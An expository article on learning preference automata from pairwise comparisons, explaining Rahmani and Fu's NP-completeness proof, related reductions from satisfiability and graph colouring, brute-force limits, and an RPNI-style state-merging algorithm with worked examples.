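# Learning exact preference models from pairwise comparisons: what NP-hardness rules out and what it leaves possible

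## Preferences over sequences and the machines that represent them

Preference learning means inferring, from a limited number of judgements, how a person or system ranks a much larger set of options. Each judgement is usually a comparison, in which someone says which of two options is better or that they are equally good. In robotics, planning and the training of language models, the options are often sequences, such as the stops on a robot's route, the steps of a plan or the words of an answer. Nobody can compare every pair of sequences, so a learner needs a compact model that determines the preference for any pair.

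One such model is a finite-state machine that sorts sequences into ranks. It gives definite answers rather than probabilities, and a person can inspect it state by state. Rahmani and Fu (2025) proved in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* that finding the smallest machine that agrees with a given set of comparisons is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves the problem quickly in every case.

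### The bee robot's garden

Rahmani and Fu work with an example from earlier research on planning. A bee robot pollinates a garden of tulips, daisies and orchids. Its battery is small, it cannot pollinate in the rain, and when it meets a bird it has to stay put until the bird leaves. It will often fall short of the best result, so its owner needs to say which lesser results are better than others. The owner has four goals in mind:

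- p1: pollinate tulips first, then at least one other kind of flower;
- p2: pollinate two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids;
- p3: pollinate only tulips;
- p4: pollinate nothing, or only one of daisies and orchids.

The owner likes p1 best and p4 least. Goals p2 and p3 lie in between, and the owner does not rank either above the other.

The symbols t, d and o stand for pollinating tulips, daisies and orchids. The robot's behavior is then a word, meaning a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet. The word td meets goal p1, but dt meets only p2, so recording which flowers the robot visited without their order would not be enough.

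*Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) defines four relations, exactly one of which holds between any two outcomes: the first is strictly better (td against dt), the second is strictly better, the owner is indifferent (d against o), or the two are incomparable (dt against t). Indifference and incomparability look alike from outside, since the owner declines to pick a winner in both cases, but only indifference is transitive: if x is as good as y, and y is as good as z, then x is as good as z. For example, the owner cannot compare dt with t, or t with ot, yet dt and ot both meet goal p2 and are equally good.

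All four can be defined from a single relation, "at least as good as". Two words are equally good when each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable when neither is. The relation has to be reflexive (every word is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). A relation with both properties is called a preorder, and it is total if no two words are incomparable.

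*Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) gives two reasons to allow incomparable pairs. A robot may have to act before it has the full preference, for instance because it has lost contact with its server. Some things may also lack a common standard, like the quality of an apple and that of a banana. The formalism uses the same symbol for both cases, but they seem to me quite different, because another question might supply the missing preference in the first case, while no number of questions would in the second.

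### Machines that sort words into ranks

A deterministic finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a word one letter at a time. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and letter. A run on a word begins at the starting state and follows one transition per letter. In the textbook version, some states are accepting, and the machine accepts a word if the run ends in one of them. A set of words is a regular language if some automaton accepts exactly the words in it.

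Acceptance sorts words into two piles. A preference automaton sorts them into as many as the preference needs. It keeps the states, the alphabet, the starting state and the transitions, and in place of the accepting states it has

- a finite set of ranks,
- a ranking function, which gives every state one rank, and
- a partial order on the ranks, which is a preorder in which no two different ranks are equally good.

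Rahmani and Fu abbreviate their name for it, preference deterministic finite automaton, to "PDFA", which elsewhere usually means a probabilistic automaton.

The preference between two words depends on the ranks of the states the machine reaches after reading each one. If the ranks are the same, the words are equally good. If one rank is above the other, its word is better. If the ranks differ and neither is above the other, the words are incomparable.

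Rahmani and Fu illustrate this with a four-state machine over the letters a and b. Each state's name is a pair of digits. The letter a flips the first digit, and b flips the second. The ranks are colours. Blue and green are both above orange but are incomparable with each other.

| State | Next state after a | Next state after b | Rank | Some words that end here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (start) | 10 | 01 | blue | the empty word, aa, bb |
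| 10 | 00 | 11 | orange | a, abb |
| 01 | 11 | 00 | orange | b, aba |
| 11 | 01 | 10 | green | ab, ba |

The run on bb goes from 00 to 01 and back to 00, which is blue. The run on a ends in 10, which is orange, so bb is better than a. The run on ab ends in 11, which is green, so ab and bb are incomparable. More generally, every word of even length is better than every word of odd length, and two words of even length are incomparable when one has an even number of a's and the other an odd number.

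States 10 and 01 have the same rank, but they can't be merged because adding an a to a word that ends in state 10 gives blue, while adding an a to one that ends in state 01 gives green. There can therefore be more states than ranks, since a state has to record whatever could affect the rank after further letters.

A preference over words is regular if some preference automaton represents it. If one automaton represents it, many do, because adding redundant states doesn't change the preference. The canonical automaton is the one with the fewest states of these. It has four states for the example above and six for the garden: nothing pollinated yet, only tulips, only daisies, only orchids, tulips and then something else, and two kinds starting with daisies or orchids. Goal p4 covers three of these six states, and each other goal covers one.

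### From planning to learning

These machines began as input for planners. In March 2022, Kulkarni and Fu described an early version for infinite words, in which the order included only some of the states. The September 2022 paper by Rahmani and colleagues introduced a version for finite words, with every state in exactly one rank, and assumed that the user would supply the machine. The planner pairs each situation the robot can be in with each state of the automaton to track how well the run is going so far, so extra states in the preference model make planning require more computation. In the garden example, even a six-state automaton increased the planning problem from 10,460 states to 36,649.

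A longer version, *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024), lets the user write goals as formulas of temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things happen. Goal p3 becomes (¬d ∧ ¬o) U (t ∧ □(¬d ∧ ¬o)), which means that tulips appear at some point and daisies and orchids never do. A program turns each formula into an ordinary automaton and runs the automata side by side, so each combined state lists one state per goal. If a word meets several goals, the construction drops any goal that is less preferred than another the word meets, and it compares words by the goals that remain. For example, if the user prefers visiting A to visiting B, a path through both ranks equally with a path through A alone. The sizes of the separate automata multiply, so four automata of three states each can give up to 81 combined states, many of them possibly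 redundant.

All of this assumes the user can state the goals and their order. Rahmani and Fu's 2025 paper drops that assumption. The learner is given only comparisons between words and has to find both the goals and their order.

### Which preferences are regular

The preference "shorter is better" is not regular. It gives each of the infinitely many word lengths its own rank, but a machine with finitely many states must send two words of different lengths to the same state and therefore ranks them equally.

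The problem arises because the machine runs on each word separately. A machine that reads two words in step, one letter of each at a time, can tell which is shorter by which runs out first. *Homomorphism Problems in Graph Databases and Automatic Structures* (2025) gives equal length as an example of a relation that can be checked in step but not word by word. *The Algebras for Automatic Relations* (2024) notes that having the same length modulo 2 can be checked word by word, and the four-state machine above relies on such parities. For preorders on infinite words, *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2025) states that a preorder that can be checked in step can also be checked word by word if and only if it has finitely many classes of equally good words. *Decision Problems for Subclasses of Rational Relations over Finite and Infinite Words* (2018)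 has a corresponding criterion that covers finite words.

Moving to the wider class would cover natural preferences, such as reaching a target in fewer steps, but it would also admit relations that are hardly preferences in the ordinary sense. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) explicitly allows cycles, in which x is preferred to y, y to z and z to x. A preference automaton cannot represent a cycle, because its ranks are partially ordered. It also always has at least one rank with nothing ranked above it. "Longer is better" has no such rank, and Bruyère and colleagues show that an endless chain of improvements can leave even a one-player game without an equilibrium.

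A preorder with finitely many ranks can still fail to be regular. Suppose that words with more a's than b's are good and all others are bad. There are only two ranks, but a machine would have to count without limit to tell them apart. Suppose it reads i copies of a in one run and a larger number j in another. If i copies of b follow in each run, the first word is bad and the second is good, so the machine must have been in different states before it read the b's. This holds for every such pair of numbers, so no finite set of states suffices. Reading two words in step does not help, because comparing a word with the empty word requires the same count. A preorder over words is regular exactly when it has finitely many ranks and the words in each rank form a regular language.

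Both counterexamples depend on words of unlimited length. If words have at most n letters, every preorder is regular, because an automaton can use a tree with one state for each possible word and give each state its word's rank. Longer words can go to any state. "Shorter is better" then needs n + 1 states, and the comparison of a's with b's needs at most 2n + 1. The full tree is much larger. For an alphabet of three letters and words of up to twelve letters, roughly the robot's battery life, it has 797,161 states, while the canonical automaton for the garden has six. For robots, plans and texts of bounded length, every preference is therefore regular, and what matters is how many states it needs.

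### Samples and consistency

The learner starts from a sample, a finite set of comparisons. Each comparison consists of two words and a verdict: the first is strictly better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. If the second word is strictly better, the comparison is recorded with the words swapped. A preference automaton is consistent with the sample if it reproduces every verdict.

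A machine can be consistent with a small sample and still be wrong. Suppose the four-state machine above represents the true preferences, and the sample records that ba is better than a, that bb is better than abb, and that aa and bb are equally good. A machine with only two states, one for even length and one for odd, with even ranked higher, reproduces all three comparisons. But it treats bb and ab as equally good, when they are in fact incomparable. Adding that comparison to the sample would rule out the two-state machine.

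### Reward models, the usual alternative

Most current work on learning from human feedback puts comparisons to a different use. It fits a reward model, a function r that gives each sequence a number, and links the numbers to people's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a person who compares A with B picks A. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is about 73 per cent, and if higher by 3, about 95 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Fitting the model means adjusting r until the choices people made have high probability.

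Rahmani and Fu object that this presumes a total order, since any two numbers are comparable. In the garden example, one could give p2 and p3 equal rewards, but that would treat incomparable goals as equally good. It also doesn't work in general, because if x is better than y and z is incomparable with both, z's reward would have to equal two different numbers. The formula does have the advantage of allowing for people who answer the same question differently on different days, whereas a preference automaton has one fixed answer for every pair.

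### P, NP and reductions

Fitting a reward model means adjusting numbers gradually, whereas finding a small automaton means choosing among separate machines. With two letters and four states there are 65,536 possible transition tables, and with ten states there are 10²⁰, not counting the choice of ranks. Complexity theory addresses whether a method can avoid trying them all. It classifies yes-or-no problems by how the work grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in that length, such as its square or cube. NP contains those where every yes has a short proof that an algorithm can check within such a bound. The smallest-consistent-model problem asks, given a sample and a number k, whether a consistent preference automaton with at most k states exists. The automaton itself is the proof of a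 yes, because an algorithm can count its states, run it on every word in the sample and compare its verdicts with the sample's. A reduction from one problem to another is a fast translation of inputs that preserves the answer, so a fast method for the second problem also gives one for the first. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. A fast algorithm for a single NP-complete problem would therefore put all of NP in P. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

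## What is proved hard, and for which meaning of exact learning

Someone who asks for an exact preference model may want any of four things:

- some consistent model, whatever its size;
- the smallest consistent model;
- the true model, meaning an automaton that represents the person's actual preference;
- correct answers to new comparisons, from a program of any form.

Rahmani and Fu proved their hardness result for the smallest consistent model. The four meanings of exact learning can give different results even on a tiny sample. An example is the earlier sample in which ba is better than a, bb is better than abb, and aa and bb are equally good. The true preferences there are those of the four-state machine with blue, orange and green ranks.

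Finding some consistent model is easy. The learner builds a tree with one state for each prefix of a word in the sample. Here the prefixes are the empty word, a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb and abb, so the tree has eight states. Different words end in different states, so the learner can rank them however the sample requires. It groups words that the sample records as equally good, directly or through a chain of such answers, and draws an arrow from the better group to the worse for each strict comparison. The answers contradict each other if the arrows form a cycle, or if two words recorded as incomparable share a group or have a path of arrows leading from one to the other. Otherwise the groups become the ranks and the arrows give their order. The remaining prefixes can have any rank, and the missing transitions can lead to any state. Rahmani and Fu estimate that working out everything that follows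 from a sample takes time proportional to at most the cube of the number of comparisons.

The smallest consistent model is the two-state machine that separates even-length words from odd-length ones. One state is too few because it would make all words equally good. This machine's transition table is the only one of the sixteen possible for two states and two letters that fits the sample.

The true model has four states, so the smallest consistent model here is wrong, even though it is unique. Rahmani and Fu likewise caution that a yes for k in their decision problem does not show that the canonical automaton has at most k states. In the example, the answer for k = 2 is yes. A no for k does show that the true automaton has more than k states, provided the person's answers are correct, because the true automaton is then consistent with the sample. When several preferences fit the sample, no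 algorithm can identify the true one from the sample alone, however long it runs.

A machine that differs from the true model can still predict most new comparisons correctly. Suppose two new words are each equally likely to end in any of the four true states. The two-state machine is wrong only if one word ends in state 00 and the other in 11, so it predicts seven comparisons in eight correctly.

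### Why the smallest model is worth wanting

Some consistent model is easy to find, but the smallest is still worth seeking because a larger one can simply memorise the answers, as the eight-state tree does. The words a and abb are both orange and so equally good, but the tree makes them incomparable because no chain of answers connects them. The tree also has no complete path for a word such as aab, so the word's predicted rank depends on where the learner happened to send a missing transition.

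*A Multivariate Analysis of Some DFA Problems* (Fernau, Heggernes and Villanger, 2013) describes the search for the smallest consistent automaton as an application of Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the shortest explanation that fits. A counting argument gives the principle some support here. With four states and three letters there are 4¹² transition tables, about 17 million, since each of the twelve combinations of state and letter can lead to any of four states. There are 355 ways to rank four states if ties and incomparable pairs are allowed, which makes about six billion preference automata. An automaton that gets at least a tenth of all comparisons wrong has at most a 0.9³⁰⁰ chance, or about 2 in 10¹⁴, of agreeing with 300 comparisons drawn at random. Adding up this chance over all six billion automata, the probability that any automaton this inaccurate agrees with all 300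 comparisons is at most about 1 in 9,000.

So if a four-state machine fits 300 random comparisons, it very probably gets more than nine in ten of the others right. The tree's fit doesn't show that it will get the others right, because some tree fits every sample without contradictions. The model only has to be small compared with the sample, not the smallest possible. But Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that, for ordinary automata, even getting close to the smallest size is hard in the worst case.

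With the right comparisons, finding the smallest consistent model recovers the true preference exactly. Suppose the canonical automaton has n states. Only finitely many automata over a given alphabet have n states or fewer, and each one that represents a different preference disagrees with the canonical automaton about at least one pair of words. A sample that includes such a pair for every wrong automaton rules them all out, so the smallest model consistent with the sample is the true one.

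### The proof

The problem is in NP because an algorithm can check a proposed automaton against the sample in time proportional to the total length of the words. The proposed automaton must also be reasonably short. Rahmani and Fu leave out this detail, which matters because k could be an enormous number written in a few digits. The prefix tree shows that a short automaton is enough. If k is at least the number of prefixes in the sample, the answer is yes whenever the comparisons don't contradict each other. If k is smaller, any automaton with at most k states has fewer states than the tree.

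For the other half of the proof, Rahmani and Fu start from an older problem about ordinary automata that is known to be NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP reduces to it. Its input is a finite set of words to accept, a finite set of words to reject, and a number k. The question is whether some automaton with at most k states accepts all of the first set and none of the second. They turn each such input into a sample of comparisons with the same k:

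- any two words to accept are equally good;
- any two words to reject are equally good;
- every word to accept is strictly better than every word to reject.

With p words to accept and r to reject, this gives p² + r² + pr comparisons, so the translation takes polynomial time. It is also correct in both directions. If an ordinary automaton with at most k states accepts and rejects the words as required, ranking its accepting states "good" and its other states "bad", with good above bad, gives a preference automaton of the same size that reproduces every comparison.

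Conversely, suppose a preference automaton with at most k states is consistent with the sample. The words to accept are equally good, so they must all end in states of one rank, and the words to reject are worse, so they must end in states of some other rank. Making the states of the first rank accepting and all others rejecting gives an ordinary automaton that solves the original problem. A fast method for comparisons would therefore also give a fast method for accepted and rejected words.

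Finding the smallest automaton is at least as hard as answering the yes-or-no question, because comparing its number of states with k gives the answer.

The comparisons between equally good words are unnecessary. If a preference automaton is consistent with the strict comparisons alone, no state can be the end of both a word to accept and a word to reject, because the two words would then have the same rank. We can therefore mark a state as accepting exactly when a word to accept ends there. The construction works as before, so the problem is NP-complete even if every answer in the sample is a strict preference.

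### Hardness for accepted and rejected words

The older result is usually credited to E. Mark Gold's 1978 paper on identifying automata from given data. In *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022) found that Gold's paper does not quite support the result for automata over two letters. Gold worked with Mealy machines, which attach outputs to transitions rather than states and can be smaller than ordinary automata. For example, a Mealy machine needs one state to recognise the words over 0 and 1 that end in 0, while an ordinary automaton needs two. A textbook by Colin de la Higuera (2010) and a later paper by Fernau and two co-authors both adapted Gold's construction to ordinary automata, but Lingg and colleagues give counterexamples to both adaptations. In one counterexample, a formula has no solution, yet the construction still allows an automaton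 of the permitted size. The difference between the two kinds of machine matters for preferences because a preference automaton attaches ranks to states, just as an ordinary automaton attaches verdicts to states.

Lingg and colleagues' own proof starts from a logic problem whose input is a list of clauses, each naming up to three variables. A positive clause requires at least one of its variables to be true, and a negative clause requires at least one to be false. It is NP-hard to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. For m clauses and n variables, they ask for an automaton with k = m + n states over the letters a and b, and they choose the sample so that any such automaton that fits it encodes a satisfying assignment.

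The automaton must accept the empty word and the word of k a's, and reject every word of 1 to k − 1 a's. Reading a's must therefore take it through all k states in a loop, with the start as the only accepting state. If two words of fewer than k a's ended in the same state, adding enough a's to bring the longer one to length k would take both to an accepting state, but the sample rejects the shorter of the two resulting words. Counting from the start, the first m states in the loop stand for the clauses and the other n for the variables.

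Further rejected words, each made of some a's, one b and more a's, ensure that the letter b leads from a clause's state to the state of a variable in that clause. A second b leads from a variable's state to the accepting state if the variable is true, and to a rejecting state if it is false. For each clause, the sample includes a word that leads to the clause's state and then ends in bb. This word is labelled as accepted if the clause is positive and as rejected if it is negative.

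For the three clauses "x₀ is false", "x₁ is true" and "x₂ is true", the automaton has six states. Reading bb takes it from the first clause to x₀, where it stays, so it correctly rejects the word. Reading abb takes it to the second clause, then to x₁, then to the accepting state. In general, a consistent automaton with k states exists exactly when the clauses have a solution.

Rahmani and Fu's translation leaves the words and the number k unchanged, so the hardness carries over to preferences with only two kinds of event.

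### A version with colours

The source of the difficulty is easier to see in a proof based on graph colouring. A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. A colouring gives every vertex a colour so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether K colours are enough is NP-complete, even for K = 3.

Chenyi Zhang reduced this problem to the one about accepted and rejected words in 2020. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, set out a slightly modified form of the reduction. The adaptation to comparisons is made here. Number the vertices v₁, v₂ and so on, and write eᵢⱼ for the edge between vᵢ and vⱼ, where i is the smaller number. Every vertex and every edge becomes a letter. The sample consists of two groups of strict comparisons:

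- for every vertex, the empty word is better than vᵢ;
- for every edge, the word vᵢeᵢⱼ is better than the word vⱼeᵢⱼ.

A consistent preference automaton with at most K + 1 states exists exactly when K colours are enough for the graph.

A colouring can be turned into an automaton with a good starting state and one bad state for each colour. From the start, each vertex letter leads to the state of that vertex's colour. The letter eᵢⱼ leads from the state of vᵢ's colour back to the start, but keeps the automaton in the state of vⱼ's colour if it is already there. These two transitions never conflict, because the ends of an edge have different colours. So vᵢeᵢⱼ ends in the good state and vⱼeᵢⱼ in a bad one, as the sample requires.

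An automaton gives a colouring in which each vertex's colour is the state that its letter leads to from the starting state. This is never the starting state itself, because the empty word is better than the vertex's letter, so there are at most K colours. The two ends of an edge get different colours because if vᵢ and vⱼ led to the same state, adding eᵢⱼ to both would again lead to one state, and neither resulting word could be better than the other.

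For example, take a square with corners v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ in order. It has four vertices and four edges, so the sample has eight comparisons:

| For the vertices | For the edges |
|---|---|
| empty word better than v₁ | v₁e₁₂ better than v₂e₁₂ |
| empty word better than v₂ | v₂e₂₃ better than v₃e₂₃ |
| empty word better than v₃ | v₃e₃₄ better than v₄e₃₄ |
| empty word better than v₄ | v₁e₁₄ better than v₄e₁₄ |

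Opposite corners can have the same colour, so two colours are enough and the smallest automaton has three states. The colour states are labelled A and B. No comparison depends on the transitions marked with a dash, so they can lead to any state.

| State | After v₁ or v₃ | After v₂ or v₄ | After e₁₂, e₃₄ or e₁₄ | After e₂₃ | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | – | – | good |
| A | – | – | Start | A | bad |
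| B | – | – | B | Start | bad |

A diagonal from v₁ to v₃ adds a ninth comparison, in which v₁e₁₃ is better than v₃e₁₃. The corners v₁, v₂ and v₃ then form a triangle and need three different colours, so the smallest automaton has four states. Adding the other diagonal as well would add a tenth comparison and require a fifth state.

Each edge comparison shows only that two words can't share a state. Checking one such restriction is trivial, but a learner must find the automaton with the fewest states that satisfies all of them, and merging two words early may rule out a better arrangement later. On a large graph, no known method avoids this in every case.

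All these samples fit preferences with only two ranks, one above the other, so the problem would still be hard for a learner who assumed a total order. The hardness therefore does not come from allowing incomparable words.

### Comparing every moment of a single run

The problem remains hard even when the sample has fewer gaps like the missing comparison between v₁ and v₂ in the square. Zhang showed that finding the smallest automaton is still hard if the sample includes a verdict on every prefix of each of its words. Dumitru and colleagues went further and proved the problem NP-complete when the sample consists of all the prefixes of a single word over two letters.

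The reduction first replaces the vertex and edge letters with short blocks of 0s and 1s. It then inserts a long block of L zeros between the vertex block and the edge block. In the sample, the word is accepted at the end of the zeros but not before, so an automaton needs a chain of about L states to count them. Vertices of the same colour can share a chain, but the two ends of an edge can't. If L is larger than the rest of the automaton, the number of chains determines the automaton's size. The graph can then be coloured with K colours exactly when some automaton with fewer than (K + 1)L states is consistent with the sample.

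By their formula, L = 47 is long enough for the square with or without one diagonal. The square alone then has a consistent automaton with fewer than 141 states. With the diagonal, the smallest consistent automaton has at least 141 states but fewer than 188.

To get a single word, Dumitru and colleagues join the separate words end to end and put an even longer block of zeros before each one. An automaton within the size limit has too few states to count two such blocks separately, so it has to return to the same state after each block and starts every word from that state.

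Rahmani and Fu's translation turns this into a result about preferences. Suppose a person watches one run of a system and compares the situation at each moment with the situation at every other moment, and the answers fall into only two ranks. Even with all these comparisons, finding the smallest consistent preference automaton is NP-complete. The proof uses very artificial runs with long blocks of zeros, so the result doesn't show that recordings of real robots are hard to learn from.

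### What the theorem leaves possible

NP-completeness describes how the work grows when nothing about the input is limited. Fernau and colleagues studied which limits help in the problem about accepted and rejected words:

| What stays small | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| two states | NP-complete |
| two letters | NP-complete |
| words of at most two letters | NP-complete |
| three states and words of at most two letters | NP-complete |
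| both the number of states and the number of letters | brute force works |

The four hard cases also apply to comparisons, because the translation changes neither the words nor k. Learning can be hard even with two states because the alphabet may grow without limit, as in the colouring example, where every vertex and edge has its own letter. Real applications often have a small fixed alphabet, like the three flowers in the garden. If the number of states is also small, a computer can try every transition table.

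For a given table, it runs the words in the sample and applies the check for contradictions to the states where they end instead of to the words themselves. If the check finds no contradiction, it also supplies the ranks and their order, so there is no need to try every ranking too.

With t states and s letters there are t^(t × s) tables. Suppose a computer checks a million tables a second and the alphabet has three letters:

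| States | Transition tables | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4¹², about 17 million | 17 seconds |
| 6 | 6¹⁸, about 10¹⁴ | about 3 years |
| 10 | 10³⁰ | about 3 × 10¹⁶ years |

The canonical automaton for the garden has six states. Many of the tables in the search differ only in the names of their states. Skipping these duplicates shortens the six-state search by a factor of up to 120, from three years to about ten days. It shortens the ten-state search by a factor of up to 362,880, but that search would still take tens of billions of years.

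Fernau and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that any algorithm can do much better than brute force in general. They assume the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, that the time needed to solve logic puzzles like the one above grows exponentially with the number of variables. If so, no algorithm can replace the exponent t × s with one that grows more slowly. But the inputs used to prove this bound have three states and very large alphabets, so we can't conclude much from it about an automaton with ten states and three letters.

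Some kinds of sample are also easy to learn from. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's 1973 algorithm finds the smallest automaton in polynomial time when the sample includes a verdict on every word up to some length. The time is polynomial in the size of the sample, but such samples are large. With three letters, there are 1,093 words of up to six letters. Rahmani and Fu's learning algorithm is fast on characteristic samples, which contain enough information for it to recover the canonical automaton. The theorem does not apply to learners that choose their own questions, since it concerns samples fixed in advance, which may be the worst possible ones.

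The theorem also leaves open how hard it is to predict new comparisons. For ordinary automata, *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) traces the hardness of prediction to Kearns and Valiant, who showed that a fast learner that predicted noticeably better than guessing on every distribution of words would break standard cryptography.

Those are again worst cases, and a typical automaton may be much easier to learn. Cheng (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word*, considers automata over two letters whose transitions are chosen at random. The learner sees random words of a fixed length and is told only whether the automaton accepts each one. Cheng gives a polynomial-time algorithm that predicts whether the automaton accepts new random words of the same length. It works for all but a small share of automata, and that share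 shrinks as the number of states grows.

No single word shows what two different continuations would do from the same hidden state, so Cheng gets this information from averages. Two runs that start in different states and read the same letters tend to merge eventually, because once they reach the same state they stay together. After a short initial stretch, the chance that two runs still apart will merge at the next letter is about 1 in n, where n is the number of states. By comparing averages over shared stretches of two consecutive lengths, the algorithm can cancel the contribution of runs that are still apart and keep that of runs that have merged.

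The method is far from practical. In the simplest version that Cheng analyses, with words of length n, the bound on the number of examples in the first batch grows roughly as n^573,722. A small numerical test was more encouraging. Given exact averages instead of estimates from data, the central step recovered 58 of 61 random automata with 6 to 16 states. But the method learns from accepted and rejected words rather than comparisons, and its guarantee covers prediction, not finding the smallest automaton consistent with a sample. It is still unknown whether the central step also works with more than two letters, which the garden would require.

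## Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Sometimes a learner has a fixed set of comparisons and can't ask for more. It can then merge the states of the prefix tree, which is fast and yields the true automaton if the sample is rich enough. It can also use a constraint solver, which finds the smallest consistent automaton for any sample but may take exponential time. Both methods need answers that don't contradict each other.

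### Merging the states of the prefix tree

Rahmani and Fu adapt RPNI, an algorithm for accepted and rejected words that José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992. Their version has four steps, and the first three closely follow the earlier method for finding some consistent model:

1. Group the equally good words into ranks.
2. Order the groups by the strict comparisons. Groups that remain unordered count as incomparable.
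3. Build the prefix tree. The state for a word in the sample gets the rank of that word's group. The other states have no rank yet.
4. Go through the states from the shortest prefix to the longest, in alphabetical order within each length. Try to merge each one with every earlier state, in the same order, and keep the first merge that succeeds.

One merge can force others. If the merged state has two transitions for the same letter, the states they lead to must also merge to keep the automaton deterministic, and this can continue down the tree. A state without a rank can merge with any other state and takes that state's rank. But if two states with different ranks would have to merge, the algorithm undoes the whole attempt and tries the next candidate. If every attempt fails, the state stays separate.

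The original RPNI works in much the same way. It keeps a merge if the resulting automaton is still consistent with the accepted and rejected words, according to *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025). *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) describes a common way to organise the search. The algorithm colours settled states red and candidates for merging blue, and considers only pairs of one red and one blue state. A blue state that cannot be merged with any red state becomes red.

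### From fifteen states to four

Rahmani and Fu run their algorithm on a sample from the four-state machine with blue, orange and green ranks. The words in the sample have fifteen distinct prefixes, so the tree has fifteen states. The comparisons put aa, bb and aabb in the blue group, and a, aba, abb, baa and bbb in the orange group. The green group includes ba, abaa and abbb. The empty word, b and aab appear only as prefixes of other words, so they have no rank.

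The algorithm first tries to merge a with the empty word. Only a has a rank, so nothing prevents this at first. But the letter a now leads from the merged state both back to that state and to aa, so aa must be merged too. Since aa is blue and a is orange, the algorithm rejects the merge.

It also fails to merge b with either earlier state, and then tries aa with the empty word. The letter b leads from the merged state to both b and aab, so these two merge, and then so do bb and aabb. There is no conflict, since bb and aabb are both blue and neither b nor aab has a rank. The algorithm keeps the merge, and twelve states are left. Four more merges succeed:

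| Merge | Further merge it forces | States left |
|---|---|---|
| ba with ab | baa with aba | 10 |
| bb with the empty word | bbb with b | 8 |
| aba with b | abaa with ab | 6 |
| abb with a | abbb with ab | 4 |

In all, five attempts succeed and twelve fail. The four remaining states have the same transitions and ranks as the true machine. Rahmani and Fu's program took 0.074 seconds on average.

### When the result is certain to be right

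The algorithm is certain to find the true automaton if the sample is characteristic. To state the conditions, call the first word that reaches a state, in the algorithm's order, the state's access word. The four-state machine has the access words a, b, ab and the empty word. A sample is characteristic if it meets four conditions:

1. It covers every transition. For every state and every letter, the access word followed by that letter is a prefix of some word in the sample, and so is the empty word. In the example, this requires the prefixes a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb, aba and abb.
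2. It separates different states. If an access word and a prefix from condition 1 lead to different states, the sample contains both of them with some common ending added, and the answers imply that the two resulting words are not equally good.
3. At least one word in the sample ends in each state.
4. The answers determine how any two words in the sample compare. If one is better or they are equally good, this follows from the answers. If nothing follows, they really are incomparable.

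Rahmani and Fu state in Theorem 3 that, on such a sample, the algorithm returns the canonical automaton in time at most proportional to m³s² + c³, where m is the total length of the words, s the number of letters and c the number of comparisons. The first term covers the merging and the second covers grouping and ordering the words.

It follows that the smallest-consistent-model problem is in P for characteristic samples. If the true automaton has n states, there are n access words, and by condition 2 no two of them can end in the same state of any consistent automaton. Every consistent automaton therefore has at least n states, so the true automaton is a smallest consistent one.

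This does not contradict the NP-completeness proof, which covers all samples, including those that aren't characteristic. The difficulty for a user is that the four conditions refer to the true automaton, which is unknown. For example, suppose the true preferences are still those of the four-state machine, and the person gives four correct answers:

- aa and the empty word are equally good;
- a and b are equally good;
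- b and aba are equally good;
- the empty word is better than a.

The algorithm returns the two-state machine that ranks words of even length above words of odd length. This would be correct if the person's preferences depended only on whether a word's length is even or odd, because the sample is characteristic for that machine. But if the four-state machine describes the person's preferences, the sample is not characteristic, and the result wrongly ranks ab equal to the empty word. The user cannot tell from the sample which case applies.

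The user can partly check whether the sample is characteristic for the true automaton by testing whether it is characteristic for the automaton that the algorithm returned. If the sample fails this test, it isn't characteristic for the true automaton, because the algorithm would otherwise have returned the true one. However, as the example shows, a sample can pass the test even when the algorithm has returned the wrong automaton.

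Dumitru and colleagues contrast characteristic samples with conditions that depend only on the structure of the sample, such as having a verdict on every word up to some length. A user can check these conditions, but meeting them can take a large sample. If the true automaton has at most n states, its access words have at most n − 1 letters, so the prefixes in condition 1 have at most n. An ending of at most n − 2 letters is enough to separate any two states. A sample with every word of up to 2n − 2 letters is therefore characteristic if the answers determine how all of them compare. With six states and three letters, such a sample has 88,573 words. For the garden, all 121 words of up to four letters would be enough, but only someone who already knew the automaton could tell.

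### How a correct answer can do harm

*Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) lists identification in the limit as a desirable guarantee for a learning algorithm. A learner with this guarantee settles on the true automaton once it has seen enough correct examples. For ordinary automata, RPNI has this property because a characteristic sample remains characteristic when more correct examples are added.

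Adding correct comparisons to the sample can make the algorithm return a wrong model. Suppose the sample with fifteen prefixes also records, correctly, that aaaa is better than a. The word aaaa is blue, but no answer links it to the other blue words, so the algorithm gives it a rank of its own. Merging aa with the empty word would put aaaa in the same state as aa. Because their ranks differ, the algorithm rejects this correct merge. The resulting model has four ranks instead of three and treats aaaa and aa as incomparable.

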